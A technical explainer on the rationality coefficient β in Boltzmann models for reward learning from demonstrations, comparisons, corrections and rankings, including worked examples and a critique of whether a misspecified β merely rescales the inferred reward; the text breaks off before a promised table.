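# Wrong rationality coefficients in reward learning from demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and rankings

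## How feedback is turned into a reward, and where the rationality coefficient enters

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from their behaviour or answers. It produces a reward function, a rule that scores what an agent does, and the agent (a robot, a game-playing program or a language model) then trains to get the highest score it can. Researchers infer these rules because good ones are hard to write by hand. For example, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early to avoid negative points.

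A person may give feedback by demonstrating a task, comparing two recordings, pushing a robot's arm onto a better path, ranking a handful of attempts or pressing an emergency stop. People make mistakes in all of these, so a learning method needs some model of how the mistakes arise. In most methods, that model has a single adjustable number, the rationality coefficient β, whose value is usually a guess and may be wrong.

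A robot and its goal are on opposite sides of a room, with a rug between them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses a grid world like this, where the reward is a weighted sum of three features: going on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, often with later rewards discounted. Suppose that for the robot's owner, going round the rug has a return of 2, crossing it 1, and staying put 0. The robot knows neither the weights nor these returns, and sees only what the owner chooses.

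### The Boltzmann choice model

Under the Boltzmann choice model, the probability that a person picks an option c is proportional to the exponential of β times its reward:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set.

For the owner of the rug this gives the following probabilities.

| β | Round the rug (2) | Across the rug (1) | Staying put (0) |
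|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | under 1% |
| towards infinity | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At β = 0, the choice is random regardless of reward. At moderate values, the person sometimes chooses a worse option, but less often when doing so would lose more reward. As β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1, and each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option has at least as much reward as every alternative.

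This formula can be derived in at least two ways. Kaufmann and colleagues assume that a person perceives the value of each option with some random noise and takes whichever looks best. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the Boltzmann formula. Jeon and colleagues assume that a person settles for good enough and falls short of the best option by some average amount ε. Of all the choice distributions with that average shortfall, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, meaning it assumes nothing further about the person. Each ε determines one β, and a larger ε gives a smaller β. Both derivations rest on assumptions and are not evidence that people choose this way.

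A learning algorithm uses the formula to infer the reward from the person's choices. The likelihood of a candidate reward is the probability that the person would have made the observed choices if that reward were the true one. Some methods look for the candidate with the highest likelihood, the maximum-likelihood estimate. Bayesian methods start with a prior, the probability of each candidate before any feedback, and multiply it by the likelihood to get the posterior, the probability after feedback. Suppose the owner's real reward and a reward with the values of the two routes swapped have equal prior probability. If the owner picks the way round once, the posterior probability of the real reward rises to 73% with β = 1 and to more than 99% with β = 5. With β = 0 it stays at 50%, because a random choice carries no information about the reward.

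The true rationality coefficient, β, describes the person's actual choices, and the assumed β is the value the algorithm uses. The procedure does not ensure that the two match.

### Four feedback types as choices from a set

Jeon and colleagues observed that very different kinds of feedback fit the same formula once one specifies a choice set and a grounding function. The choice set is everything the person could have done, whether or not anyone spelled it out. The grounding function maps each option to a trajectory so that the reward function can score it. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen a trajectory in which it halts and stays where it is over the one it was about to complete.

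Pairwise comparisons are the simplest case. The set holds two trajectories, ξ₁ and ξ₂, and the Boltzmann formula reduces to a logistic curve in the difference of their returns, known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂ | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(ξ₁) − r(ξ₂)])).

For rankings the usual extension is the Plackett-Luce model. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) presents it as a series of separate choices: the person picks the best item, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. With the items numbered from best to worst,

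P(ranking | r) = Πₖ exp(β · r(ξₖ)) / Σ exp(β · r(ξⱼ)), where the sum runs over the items j ≥ k not yet placed.

At β = 1, the owner of the rug puts all three outcomes in the right order a little under half the time (0.67 × 0.73). The model also assumes Luce's axiom of choice, under which the odds between two items do not depend on what other items are available. With two items, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) notes in an appendix where the ranking formula has no β. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) applies the same model to ranked segments of trajectories in a simulator.

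Corrections need a less obvious grounding. A robot arm is following a trajectory ξ, and at some moment the person pushes it by an amount Δq. Jeon and colleagues spread that push smoothly over the rest of the path while holding the end points fixed, which yields an altered trajectory, here ξ[Δq]. The choice set contains every push the person might have given:

P(Δq | r) = exp(β · r(ξ[Δq])) / Σ exp(β · r(ξ[Δq′])), where the sum runs over all possible pushes Δq′.

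A cruder version keeps only two options, the original trajectory and the corrected one, and so treats a correction as a comparison. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this version.

Demonstrations have the largest choice set. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as one choice among all possible trajectories. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that this cannot be right where chance plays a part: if the wheels may slip, nobody can select a particular trajectory in advance. They model a demonstration as a chain of choices between actions instead. This takes two more definitions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and a Q-function gives the expected return from taking action a in state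 s and following some policy from then on. The likelihood is then a product over the steps t of the demonstration:

P(ξ | r) = Πₜ exp(β · Q(sₜ, aₜ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(sₜ, b)), where the sum is over all actions b available in state sₜ.

Two Q-functions are in use here, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set out both. The optimal Q-function supposes perfect behaviour after the current step, so the demonstrator is noisy now and flawless later. The soft Q-function supposes that the noisy choices continue, and adds a bonus for randomness with weight 1/β:

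Q(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, s′) + γ · (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q(s′, b)) ],

where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount rate and the sum runs over the actions b available in s′. In the soft version β appears both in the choice of action and inside the value of the future. That looks as if it might complicate matters, but multiplying the equation through by β leaves an equation in which the reward occurs only as the product β · r. The optimal Q-function is simpler still, because it doubles when the reward doubles. So in all four likelihoods β multiplies the reward and does nothing else, and a person with strong preferences and a shaky hand produces the same data as one with weak preferences and a steady hand.

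A learner with several kinds of feedback multiplies their likelihoods together if the observations are independent given the reward. Jeon and colleagues write this product with a separate coefficient βᵢ for each observation. The framework has remained in use, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six types of feedback, including numerical ratings.

### Which value people use

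Most papers have not used that freedom to give each observation its own β. Ghosal and colleagues found that many earlier papers leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. They found that others, including Jeon and colleagues' own paper, apply a single constant, often chosen by rule of thumb, to every feedback type. Christiano and colleagues, whose 2017 work on learning from comparisons did much to popularise the approach, also left β out. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, they assumed that the person follows the Boltzmann model 90% of the time and answers at random otherwise.

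Recent work often still uses a single β for all feedback or relies on the designer to set it. Larian and colleagues use the same β in their formulas for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods for inverse reinforcement learning, the usual name for reward learning from demonstrations, still require the designer to supply β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the standard approach as using one fixed parameter for the overall noisiness of the feedback. One exception is *MAVRL* (2026), which gives demonstrations and preferences separate coefficients when it simulates human feedback, with a value of 5 for preferences, though the experimenters choose the true β in these simulations.

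There is little reason to expect people to be equally noisy in every type of feedback, so using a single rationality coefficient for all of them could be harmful. Steering a robot through a room takes skill, quick reactions and a decent interface, while judging two recordings of the result takes only attention. Ghosal and colleagues built this contrast into a study with seven participants by making the controls for demonstrations slippery and keeping the comparisons easy. The participants answered the comparisons close to optimally.

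Another, less visible reason follows from Jeon and colleagues' derivation. The shortfall ε determines β only for a given choice set, so the same degree of carelessness can correspond to different coefficients. Suppose the owner of the rug loses 0.2 of return on average, whatever the task. That shortfall corresponds to a β of about 1.4 in a comparison of the two routes, and about 1.7 if staying put is also an option. No single β fits both cases, and real demonstrations have choice sets far larger than three options.

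### What a wrong value can do to the reward

Suppose the owner prefers the way round to the way across in 73% of comparisons. Under the logistic formula, β times the difference in return is then 1, so a learner infers a difference of 1 if it uses β = 1, 0.5 if it uses β = 2, and 2 if it uses β = 0.5. If the same factor applies to every difference in the problem, the result is a rescaling error, meaning that the inferred reward is the true reward multiplied by one positive number. This does not change the policy ordering, which is the ranking of all policies by expected total reward. An agent that simply maximises the inferred reward therefore has zero regret, where regret is the true reward it loses by acting on the inferred reward.

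The outcomes can also keep their order while their spacing changes. Suppose the true returns are 2 for going round, 1 for crossing the rug and 0 for staying put, but the learner infers 4, 1 and 0. This error does no harm in a world without chance, because the best outcome is still ranked first. But suppose a robot that tries to go round succeeds only 40% of the time and otherwise remains stuck at the start. The true expected return of trying is then 0.8, less than the 1 from crossing the rug. Under the inferred reward it is 1.6, so the robot wrongly tries to go round.

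Skalse and colleagues give the general result behind this. In some environments, any transformation of the reward that preserves the order of single rewards and leaves zero at zero also preserves the order of trajectory fragments. Far fewer transformations preserve the order of lotteries over trajectories. They can only multiply the reward by a positive number and make changes of no consequence, such as adding a constant to the return of every trajectory or giving a new reward to a transition that can never occur.

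In the worst case, the inferred reward reverses the order of the outcomes themselves. If it ranks crossing the rug above going around it, the robot crosses the rug even when the outcomes are certain, and the owner loses 1 each time. This is an ordering error, and so is a change in the order of policies alone, because in both cases the inferred reward ranks some outcomes or policies differently from the true reward.

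Researchers disagree about which of these errors a wrong β causes. Some think it only rescales the reward, a view supported by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate's theorem on the robustness of reward learning to mistaken models of human choice. Ghosal and colleagues argue that a wrong β, especially one that is too high, corrupts the inferred reward, and that designers should fit β to data for each feedback type. Others argue that people often err systematically, for example by planning only a few steps ahead, and that no value of β can represent such errors.

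## The view that a wrong coefficient only rescales the reward

The case for treating a wrong β as harmless starts from the fact that β only ever multiplies the reward, so a change in the reward can make up exactly for an error in β. Suppose the owner of the rug chooses with a true β of 0.5 and the algorithm assumes 2. The true reward then fits the owner's choices badly, because with β = 2 it implies a far steadier hand than the owner has. A quarter of the true reward fits them perfectly, since 2 × (r/4) = 0.5 × r. For any two positive values of β, the reward that fits is

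inferred reward = (true β / assumed β) × true reward.

The ratio in brackets is one positive number, so this is a rescaling error and leaves the policy ordering intact.

### The argument for each feedback type

In comparisons, the logarithm of the odds that the owner picks one trajectory over another equals β times the difference in their returns. The algorithm estimates these log-odds from the data and divides them by its assumed β to infer the difference. The true returns are still 2, 1 and 0, so the two routes beat staying put by 2 and 1. If the true β is 0.5, the log-odds are 1 and 0.5. With an assumed β of 2, the algorithm infers differences of 0.5 and 0.25.

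| Comparison | True gap | How often the owner picks the better option | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round the rug or staying put | 2 | 73% | 0.5 |
| Across the rug or staying put | 1 | 62% | 0.25 |
| Round the rug or across it | 1 | 62% | 0.25 |

The last row is a check on the other two, because the inferred gaps have to add up. They do, since returns of 0.5, 0.25 and 0 reproduce all three percentages. These returns also give the right answer for the robot that succeeds in going round only 40% of the time. Under the inferred reward, trying to go round is worth 0.2 and crossing is worth 0.25, so the robot crosses.

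The same argument applies to corrections and to rankings, where the substitution leaves every factor in the Plackett-Luce formula unchanged. The owner ranks all three outcomes correctly 32% of the time (0.51 × 0.62), whether one computes this from the true returns with β = 0.5 or from the inferred returns with β = 2.

Demonstrations take one more step, because the formula contains Q-values and these depend on the reward themselves. The optimal Q-function solves the equation

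Q(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, b) ],

where the maximum runs over the actions b available in the next state s′. Now multiply the reward by a positive number k. If Q solves the old equation, kQ solves the new one, because the largest of several numbers multiplied by k is k times the largest. The equation has only one solution, so kQ is the optimal Q-function for the reward k · r. With k = true β / assumed β, the product of the assumed β and kQ equals the true β times Q, and every action keeps its probability. The number k has to be positive, since a negative factor would turn the best action into the worst.

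The soft Q-function belongs to the maximum causal entropy model, where the bonus for randomness has weight α = 1/β. With X standing for βQ, the soft equation becomes

X(s, a) = E[ β · r(s, a, s′) + γ · log Σ exp(X(s′, b)) ],

and the demonstrator takes action a with probability exp(X(s, a)) / Σ exp(X(s, b)). The only β left stands next to the reward, so replacing r with k · r again makes up for the wrong β.

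This algebra holds for any amount of data. Whatever choices the owner makes, their likelihood under the reward k · r and the assumed β equals their likelihood under r and the true β. A maximum-likelihood learner with the wrong β therefore returns k times the reward that a learner with the right β would have returned. If the owner compares the two routes ten times, there is about a 13% chance that they pick crossing the rug six or more times. Both learners would then wrongly assign crossing the higher reward, even though one of them uses the true β.

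### What Skalse and Abate proved

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generalised this kind of algebra to show which mistakes about a demonstrator are harmless. They define a behavioural model as a function that takes a reward and returns the policy a person with that reward would follow. The person follows the true model g, while the algorithm assumes a model f. The algorithm is given the policy that g produces from the true reward, and it returns some reward from which f would produce the same policy.

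Skalse and Abate use two standards for when two rewards count as equivalent. The weaker one requires the rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one requires them to have the same policy ordering. They prove that two rewards share a policy ordering exactly when some combination of three kinds of change turns one into the other. The first multiplies the reward by a positive number. The second, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. These additions cancel along a path, except for an amount that depends only on the starting state. The third moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing its expected reward.

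f is robust to g if every reward the algorithm could learn is equivalent to the true one. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f would lead to an equivalent reward if it were correct, and that f can produce every policy that g can.

By a short lemma, if f is good enough when correct, it is robust to exactly those models built by changing the reward in a harmless way and then applying f. For the Boltzmann model and the policy ordering, three kinds of change are harmless: potential shaping, moving reward between outcomes, and multiplying the reward by a positive constant. The first two leave a Boltzmann policy unchanged, so they yield no new model. Multiplying the reward has the same effect on the policy as multiplying β. Their Theorem 3.2 therefore states that the Boltzmann model preserves the policy ordering if the person follows a Boltzmann model with a different positive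 β, but under no other error.

Theorem 3.4 gives the same result for maximum causal entropy and its weight α. The printed proof mistakenly multiplies α by the reward's scale factor instead of dividing by it, but the conclusion still holds because the new weight is positive either way.

Theorem 3.1 uses the weaker standard, which allows much larger errors in the model of the person. If the person takes every action with some probability and the optimal actions with the highest probability, an algorithm that assumes the Boltzmann model infers a reward with the right optimal policies, even if the person's choices follow no Boltzmann formula. For example, suppose an owner goes round the rug 60% of the time, crosses it 20% of the time and stays put 20% of the time. At an assumed β of 1, the algorithm infers that going round is better than either alternative by 1.1, the logarithm of 3, and that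 crossing and staying put are equally good. It identifies the best option correctly, but if a cupboard now blocks the way round, the robot has no reason to prefer crossing to staying put, although the owner prefers crossing. Skalse and colleagues add that reinforcement learning often stops short of the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too.

Theorem 3.2 holds only "under no other error", so it supports the view that a wrong β is harmless when the Boltzmann model is otherwise correct, but not the idea that the model is a safe approximation to people in general. Skalse and Abate themselves are pessimistic about inverse reinforcement learning as a whole, partly because small errors in the discount rate or in assumptions about how the environment works can do great damage.

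### When β depends on the reward

People may take more care when more is at stake, in which case β rises with the reward rather than being a fixed trait. Theorem 3.2 covers this case, since the true β can be any positive function of the whole reward function without changing the policy ordering.

On this view, a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward because each dataset comes from a person with one reward, and one reward gives one value of β. Suppose three policies have returns of 2, 1 and 0 for the owner of a cheap rug, who chooses with β = 0.5, and returns of 20, 10 and 0 for the owner of an heirloom, who chooses with β = 2. An algorithm that assumes β = 2 for both infers returns of 0.5, 0.25 and 0 for the first owner and 20, 10 and 0 for the second. It ranks the policies correctly for each owner, but makes the heirloom owner appear to have 40 times as much at stake as the rug owner,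 when the true figure is 10. A robot would need that comparison to weigh the two owners' wishes, but not to serve only one of them.

This dependence involves the whole reward function. If the same owner is careful over some choices and careless over others, the choices in the dataset have different values of β and the theorem does not apply.

The 2023 theorem lets the assumed β vary with the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) restates the result with a constant assumed β, which is safer. Suppose an algorithm assumed that β equals 1 divided by the size of the reward. Doubling the reward would then halve β and leave the predicted behaviour unchanged. The algorithm could not explain an owner who chooses more consistently than its model allows, because a larger reward would not make the predicted choices more consistent.

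In the same paper, Skalse and Abate argue that this tolerance is probably not a quirk of two particular models. Suppose a behavioural model varies continuously with the reward and ignores its scale. Shrinking a reward towards zero then never changes the policy, yet by continuity the policy must approach the one that goes with a reward of zero everywhere. Every reward therefore produces that same policy, which makes the model useless. So a useful continuous model must respond to the reward's scale for at least some rewards. If it also recovers the policy ordering when it is correct, we can rescale the reward to build a different model to which it is robust. For the Boltzmann model, that different model is a Boltzmann model with another β.

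### How large the error is

Robustness in this sense is all or nothing, so one might still ask whether a badly wrong β does more harm than a slightly wrong one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces equivalence with a distance between rewards. It removes the two harmless kinds of change other than scaling, divides each reward by its length, and takes half the ordinary distance between the results. This distance ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 exactly when the two rewards order policies the same way. The distance is 0 for a wrong β or α, however large the mistake.

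A more obvious measure of distance would give a different answer here. If each set of three returns is treated as a point in space, the true returns (2, 1, 0) and the inferred returns (0.5, 0.25, 0) are 1.68 apart, although they rank every policy the same way. The returns (0.1, 0.05, 0) and (−0.1, −0.05, 0) are only 0.22 apart but rank policies in opposite orders. Judging a reward by this distance from the truth therefore counts a harmless rescaling as a serious error, and may overlook a reversal.

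### The conditions

The guarantee depends on four conditions, and most of the dispute about β is over how often they hold.

The theorems assume unlimited data, because the algorithm must match the person's policy exactly. With less data the inferred reward contains sampling error, but as the example of the ten comparisons showed, a wrong β adds no error of its own to a maximum-likelihood estimate. If the owner picks the way round all ten times, however, the likelihood keeps rising as the inferred gap grows, so no finite estimate maximizes it. Designers usually add a prior or a penalty on large rewards to solve this, and the assumed β then affects the estimate.

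The algorithm must also be free to choose the rescaled reward. It is if the candidates form a scale-free reward class, which contains every positive multiple of each of its members. Weighted sums of features qualify if the weights can take any value, but not if the designer fixes the length of the weight vector, as is common. In their 2024 work on distances, Skalse and Abate allow only changes that keep the reward inside the class. Their 2023 paper shows that restricting the class leaves the theorems largely unchanged, but the assumed model must still be able to produce the observed policy from a reward in the class. If the true reward needs dividing by four and the class does not contain a quarter of it, the guarantee no longer holds.

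A wrong β only rescales the reward if a single β describes all the data. If the owner's comparisons have a β of 4 and the demonstrations a β of 0.5, an algorithm that assumes 2 for both would need to double the reward to fit the comparisons and quarter it to fit the demonstrations, so no single reward can fit both.

Last, the data must be possible under the assumed model. The Boltzmann formula gives every action some probability, so it cannot exactly describe an owner who never crosses the rug. Skalse and Abate consider this minor, because most sensible algorithms would treat the missing action as a rare one. A Boltzmann model with an unrestricted reward can reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability. Demonstrations therefore meet the condition easily, but for the same reason a perfect fit is no evidence that the person follows the Boltzmann model.

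Comparisons are harder to fit. In the table above, the two routes have log-odds of 1 and 0.5 when compared with staying put, so the log-odds between them must be 0.5. If the owner preferred the way round to crossing in 80% of comparisons, no set of returns would reproduce all three percentages at any β.

### Why assuming perfect choice is a different case

Theorem 3.3 shows that assuming perfect behaviour is different from assuming a very large β. An algorithm that assumes the demonstrator is optimal is not guaranteed to recover the policy ordering, even when the assumption is true. It can at most recover the set of optimal policies, and only if the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least sometimes. Even then, it is not robust to any error in the assumption.

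In a given state, an optimal demonstrator reveals only which actions are optimal, which is not enough to determine the policy ordering. With three actions, there are seven possible non-empty sets of optimal actions, but the three returns can be spaced in infinitely many ways that affect the ordering. An owner who always goes round the rug might have returns of 2, 1 and 0 for the three actions, or 2, 1.9 and 0, or 2, 0 and 1. The 2024 restatement adds the one exception, an environment with a single state and two actions, where knowing the optimal actions determines the ordering.

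When β is finite, the owner's mistakes carry information about the sizes of the reward gaps. At β = 5, the owner crosses the rug instead of going round it about once in 150 choices, and does nothing about once in 22,000. With unlimited data, these rare mistakes are enough to recover both gaps. When β is infinite, the owner makes no mistakes, so the sizes of the gaps can't be recovered.

If the owner's true β stays at 0.5 while the algorithm's assumed β grows, the inferred returns shrink. They are 0.5, 0.25 and 0 at an assumed β of 2, and 0.0005, 0.00025 and 0 at 2,000. Their order is right at every finite value, but in the limit all three are zero. An algorithm that assumes perfect behaviour also infers that the owner is indifferent between the three options, because the owner chooses each of them at some point and every choice is assumed to be optimal.

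The theorem's sharp distinction between finite and infinite β holds only with unlimited data. A person with a β of 20 would cross the rug about twice in a billion choices, and no real dataset could distinguish that person from a perfectly rational one.

### What comparisons without noise leave out

The same thing happens with comparisons, so a person who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than a person who makes none. Skalse and colleagues work out what each kind of comparison determines about the reward when data are unlimited and β is known.

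With Boltzmann noise, comparisons between trajectory fragments determine the reward of every transition that can occur, because comparing a single step with an empty fragment gives the reward of that step. Comparisons between full trajectories determine the reward except for a constant added to every return and the rewards of transitions that no trajectory reaches. Neither affects the policy ordering. If the assumed β is wrong, both kinds of comparison give the same information, but the learned rewards are all multiplied by the same positive constant.

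Without noise, comparisons show only the order of the returns. Suppose one owner has returns of 2, 1 and 0 and another has 4, 1 and 0. If neither ever makes a mistake, they answer every comparison in the same way. If both choose with β = 0.5, the first prefers the way round to crossing the rug 62% of the time and the second 82% of the time, so the algorithm can tell them apart. The robot with the 40% success rate should try to go round only for the second owner, but it can't work this out from the order of the outcomes alone. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study are enough for finding an optimal policy, but that noiseless comparisons may not be.

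The view that a wrong β is harmless assumes that a learner can infer the sizes of the reward gaps from how often the owner errs. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of Boltzmann noise. Suppose the noise in each comparison instead follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the owner compares each route only with staying put. The true gaps are 2 for going round and 1 for crossing, so the owner gives the better answer 98% and 84% of the time. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers gaps of 3.76 and 1.67, which makes the gap for going round 2.25 times the gap for crossing, when it is really twice as large. A robot with a 47% chance of getting round would then wrongly try it. Assuming a different β would multiply both gaps by the same number and leave the ratio at 2.25.

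## The view that the coefficient should be fitted for each feedback type

The guarantee that a wrong β only rescales the reward holds when the learner has unlimited data and can choose a reward of any size. Ghosal and colleagues study a learner with only five answers from the person and a fixed list of candidate rewards. They argue that designers should fit β to data separately for each feedback type rather than leave it at its default.

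Ghosal and colleagues argue that demonstrations and comparisons differ in difficulty, so a single default β is wrong for at least one of them. They also consider it much less harmful to underestimate β than to overestimate it. If the assumed β is too high, the learner gives the person's mistakes too much weight and distorts the reward to fit them, whereas a β that is too low leads it to draw weaker conclusions than the data support. They therefore advise designers without a good estimate to guess low.

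Other researchers have since divided the feedback more finely. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses two sets of demonstrations, one given without guidance and one given with instructions to attend to particular features. Each set has its own coefficient for each feature, but both sets share one reward. Each coefficient multiplies the weight of its feature, so an owner who forgets about the dirt on the rug and an owner who doesn't mind it give the same unguided demonstrations. Guided demonstrations can be used to distinguish the two. An error in one of these coefficients changes the weight of one feature relative to the others, rather than rescaling the whole reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* goes further and sets a separate β for each comparison.

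### The simulations

Ghosal and colleagues test their view on a 10 by 10 grid of coloured squares with a goal in the bottom right corner. Each of the four colours has its own reward, and moves don't always go in the intended direction. The four rewards form a vector of length 1, and the learner considers 1,000 such vectors, spread over all possible directions. Because they all have the same length, the learner can't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards.

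A simulated person gives one type of feedback at a time: demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops. For an emergency stop, the person sees the robot's planned trajectory ξ and picks the moment t at which it should end. The options are all the shortened versions of the trajectory, so

P(t | ξ, r) = exp(β · r(ξ[0:t])) / Σ exp(β · r(ξ[0:k])), where the sum runs over every possible stopping time k.

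The simulated people follow the Boltzmann model exactly, with a range of true values of β. Three learners try to infer the reward. The default learner assumes β = 1, and the oracle uses the true β. The fitted learner first estimates β from calibration tasks, in which the simulated person gives twenty extra answers, five for each of four known rewards. None of these answers concern the reward it has to infer. Its estimates of β had a mean error of about 0.05 for all three feedback types.

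Each learner gets five pieces of feedback about the unknown reward, computes the posterior over the 1,000 candidate rewards and takes its mean. A robot then follows the best policy for that mean reward. Ghosal and colleagues score the robot by normalised regret, which is 0 if it does as well as it would with the true reward and 1 if it does no better than a random policy.

When people were very noisy, with a true β far below 1, the default learner had clearly higher regret than the fitted learner for all three feedback types, while the fitted learner did about as well as the oracle. When the true β was above 1, the default of 1 was too low, but the default learner's regret stayed close to that of the other two. Results were similar for short-sighted demonstrators. Lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.5 brought the default learner closer to the fitted one, and raising it to 5 made it worse.

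In this grid, a person with a β of 1 can be very accurate, because rewards add up along a path. Suppose two paths differ in ten squares, and the first path's colour is worth 0.5 more in each. The returns then differ by 5, so a person with β = 1 picks the better path 99% of the time, while a person with β = 0.1 picks it only 62% of the time.

Underestimation looks worse when Ghosal and colleagues measure the squared error between the inferred and true colour rewards. By this measure, the default learner does worse than the others with accurate people too. This may be because of the length of the posterior mean. An average of vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1, and it gets shorter as the posterior spreads. A posterior mean that points in exactly the right direction but has length 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, yet it leads to the same best policy as the truth if the colours are the only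 source of reward. Ghosal and colleagues instead attribute the result to constants, since adding the same amount to every colour can leave behaviour unchanged. That is doubtful in a grid where the run ends at the goal, because a bonus on every square makes long routes more attractive.

### A perfect person and a low β

Ghosal and colleagues explain the asymmetry with three propositions. According to Proposition 1, if a person always makes the best choice, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for every finite β the learner might assume. This would make underestimating β safe with an accurate person.

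The proof doesn't work. It drops the sum from the denominator of the Boltzmann formula and argues that the true reward maximises the numerator, because the chosen option has the highest true reward. But another candidate reward may give that option a higher value than the true reward does. The sum also differs between candidate rewards, so a learner can't ignore it. The version that Ghosal and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2023 contains the same proof.

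A case with two options shows the problem. Let option 1 have one unit of a first feature and option 2 one unit of a second, and let the true weights be (0.8, 0.6), a vector of length 1. Option 1 is worth 0.8 and option 2 is worth 0.6, so a perfect person picks option 1. The likelihood of that choice is

1 / (1 + exp(−β · (w₁ − w₂))),

which is highest where w₁ − w₂ is largest. Among vectors of length 1, that is at (0.71, −0.71). With β = 1, these weights give the choice a probability of 80%, against 55% for the true weights. The top of the fraction alone would peak somewhere else again, at (1, 0). The true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate only at β = 0, where every reward is.

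A robot with the mistaken weights (0.71, −0.71) correctly prefers option 1 to option 2. But if it has to choose between option 2 and an option worth nothing, it picks the worthless one and misses out on option 2's value of 0.6.

Part of the proposition still holds in this example. The peak is in the same place for every positive β, although that place isn't the true reward. If all directions are equally likely beforehand, the posterior mean also points towards (0.71, −0.71) at every positive β, and β changes only its length. A wrong β can therefore mislead this learner only when there are several choices to weigh against each other.

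Under the true reward, the choice of a person who always chooses a best option is at least as probable as chance, and its probability rises with β. In the limit of infinite β, the probability reaches 1 if the chosen option was the only best one. The true reward is then a maximum-likelihood estimate, but so is every other reward that makes the chosen option the only best one.

The proposition as stated still fails if the learner can choose rewards of any size. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders. It proves that after one order no maximum-likelihood estimate exists if the weights are unlimited, for the same reason as when the owner picks the way round ten times out of ten. The true reward can bring the likelihood as close to 1 as any other reward can, but only by growing without limit.

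### Whether a higher β always means more confidence

Ghosal and colleagues state in Proposition 2 that the learner becomes more confident, or overconfident, as the assumed β increases. They measure confidence by Shannon entropy, which is high when the posterior spreads evenly over many rewards and low when it concentrates on a few.

Their proof covers the two extremes. At β = 0 the feedback has no effect, so a learner that starts with equal probabilities keeps them, and entropy stays at its maximum. As β goes to infinity, the posterior probability of any reward under which the person's choice was not the best goes to zero. The entropy over the remaining rewards can't exceed the entropy over the full list at the start, but many rewards may remain. If the list covers all directions evenly, one comparison rules out only about half of it, leaving around 500 of the 1,000 candidates.

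The proposition claims that entropy falls steadily as β rises between the extremes, but the proof gives no argument for this, and it is not true in general. Suppose the owner of the rug chooses the way around it over the way across, and the learner has two equally probable candidates. The way around scores higher under both, by 1 under one and by 0.2 under the other. At β = 0 the posterior is 50–50. At β = 2 the candidate with the larger gap has a probability of 60%, because the choice is more likely under it. At β = 20 the choice is almost certain under both candidates, so the posterior is back to roughly 50–50 and the learner is less confident than at β = 2.

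In many cases, confidence rises with β. For example, entropy falls steadily as β increases when there is one comparison and the list of candidates includes the opposite of each one. Even then, only some of the rise in confidence is overconfidence, because the data support the learner's stronger conclusions up to the true β.

### What a mistake costs the true reward

According to Proposition 3, when the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β increases. The proof is sound within its scope. If the chosen option is worse than the best one by some gap, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−β · gap). For a gap of 1, that limit is 37% at β = 1 and under 1% at β = 5.

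This is an upper limit, though, and the likelihood itself need not fall as soon as β rises above 0, although in a comparison it does. If three options are worth 2, 1.5 and 0 and a person picks the second-best, the likelihood of the true reward first rises from 33% at β = 0 to 36% at β = 0.5, because the person avoided the worst option. It then drops to 27% at β = 2 and 8% at β = 5, because the person also missed the best one.

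The posterior depends on how well the true reward explains the answers compared with its rivals, so correct answers can make up for mistakes. If the owner repeatedly compares the same two routes, each correct answer helps the true reward exactly as much as each mistake hurts it. The majority of answers then determines whether the posterior favors the true reward or its mirror image, at every positive β. A high β can change the outcome only if the answers concern different pairs.

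Suppose an owner compares four pairs of routes, and in each pair the better route's reward is higher by 1. The owner's true β is 1 and they judge three pairs correctly and one incorrectly, which is a typical result. The learner has two equally probable candidates, the true reward and a false one. The false reward is higher for the worse route in every pair, by 0.2 in the three pairs the owner judged correctly and by 1 in the other.

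A second owner never makes mistakes and compares three pairs of routes. In each pair, the better route leads by 0.5 under the true reward. The false reward favors the chosen route by 2 in two of the pairs and the rejected route by 0.5 in the third. The table gives the posterior probability of the true reward for both owners.

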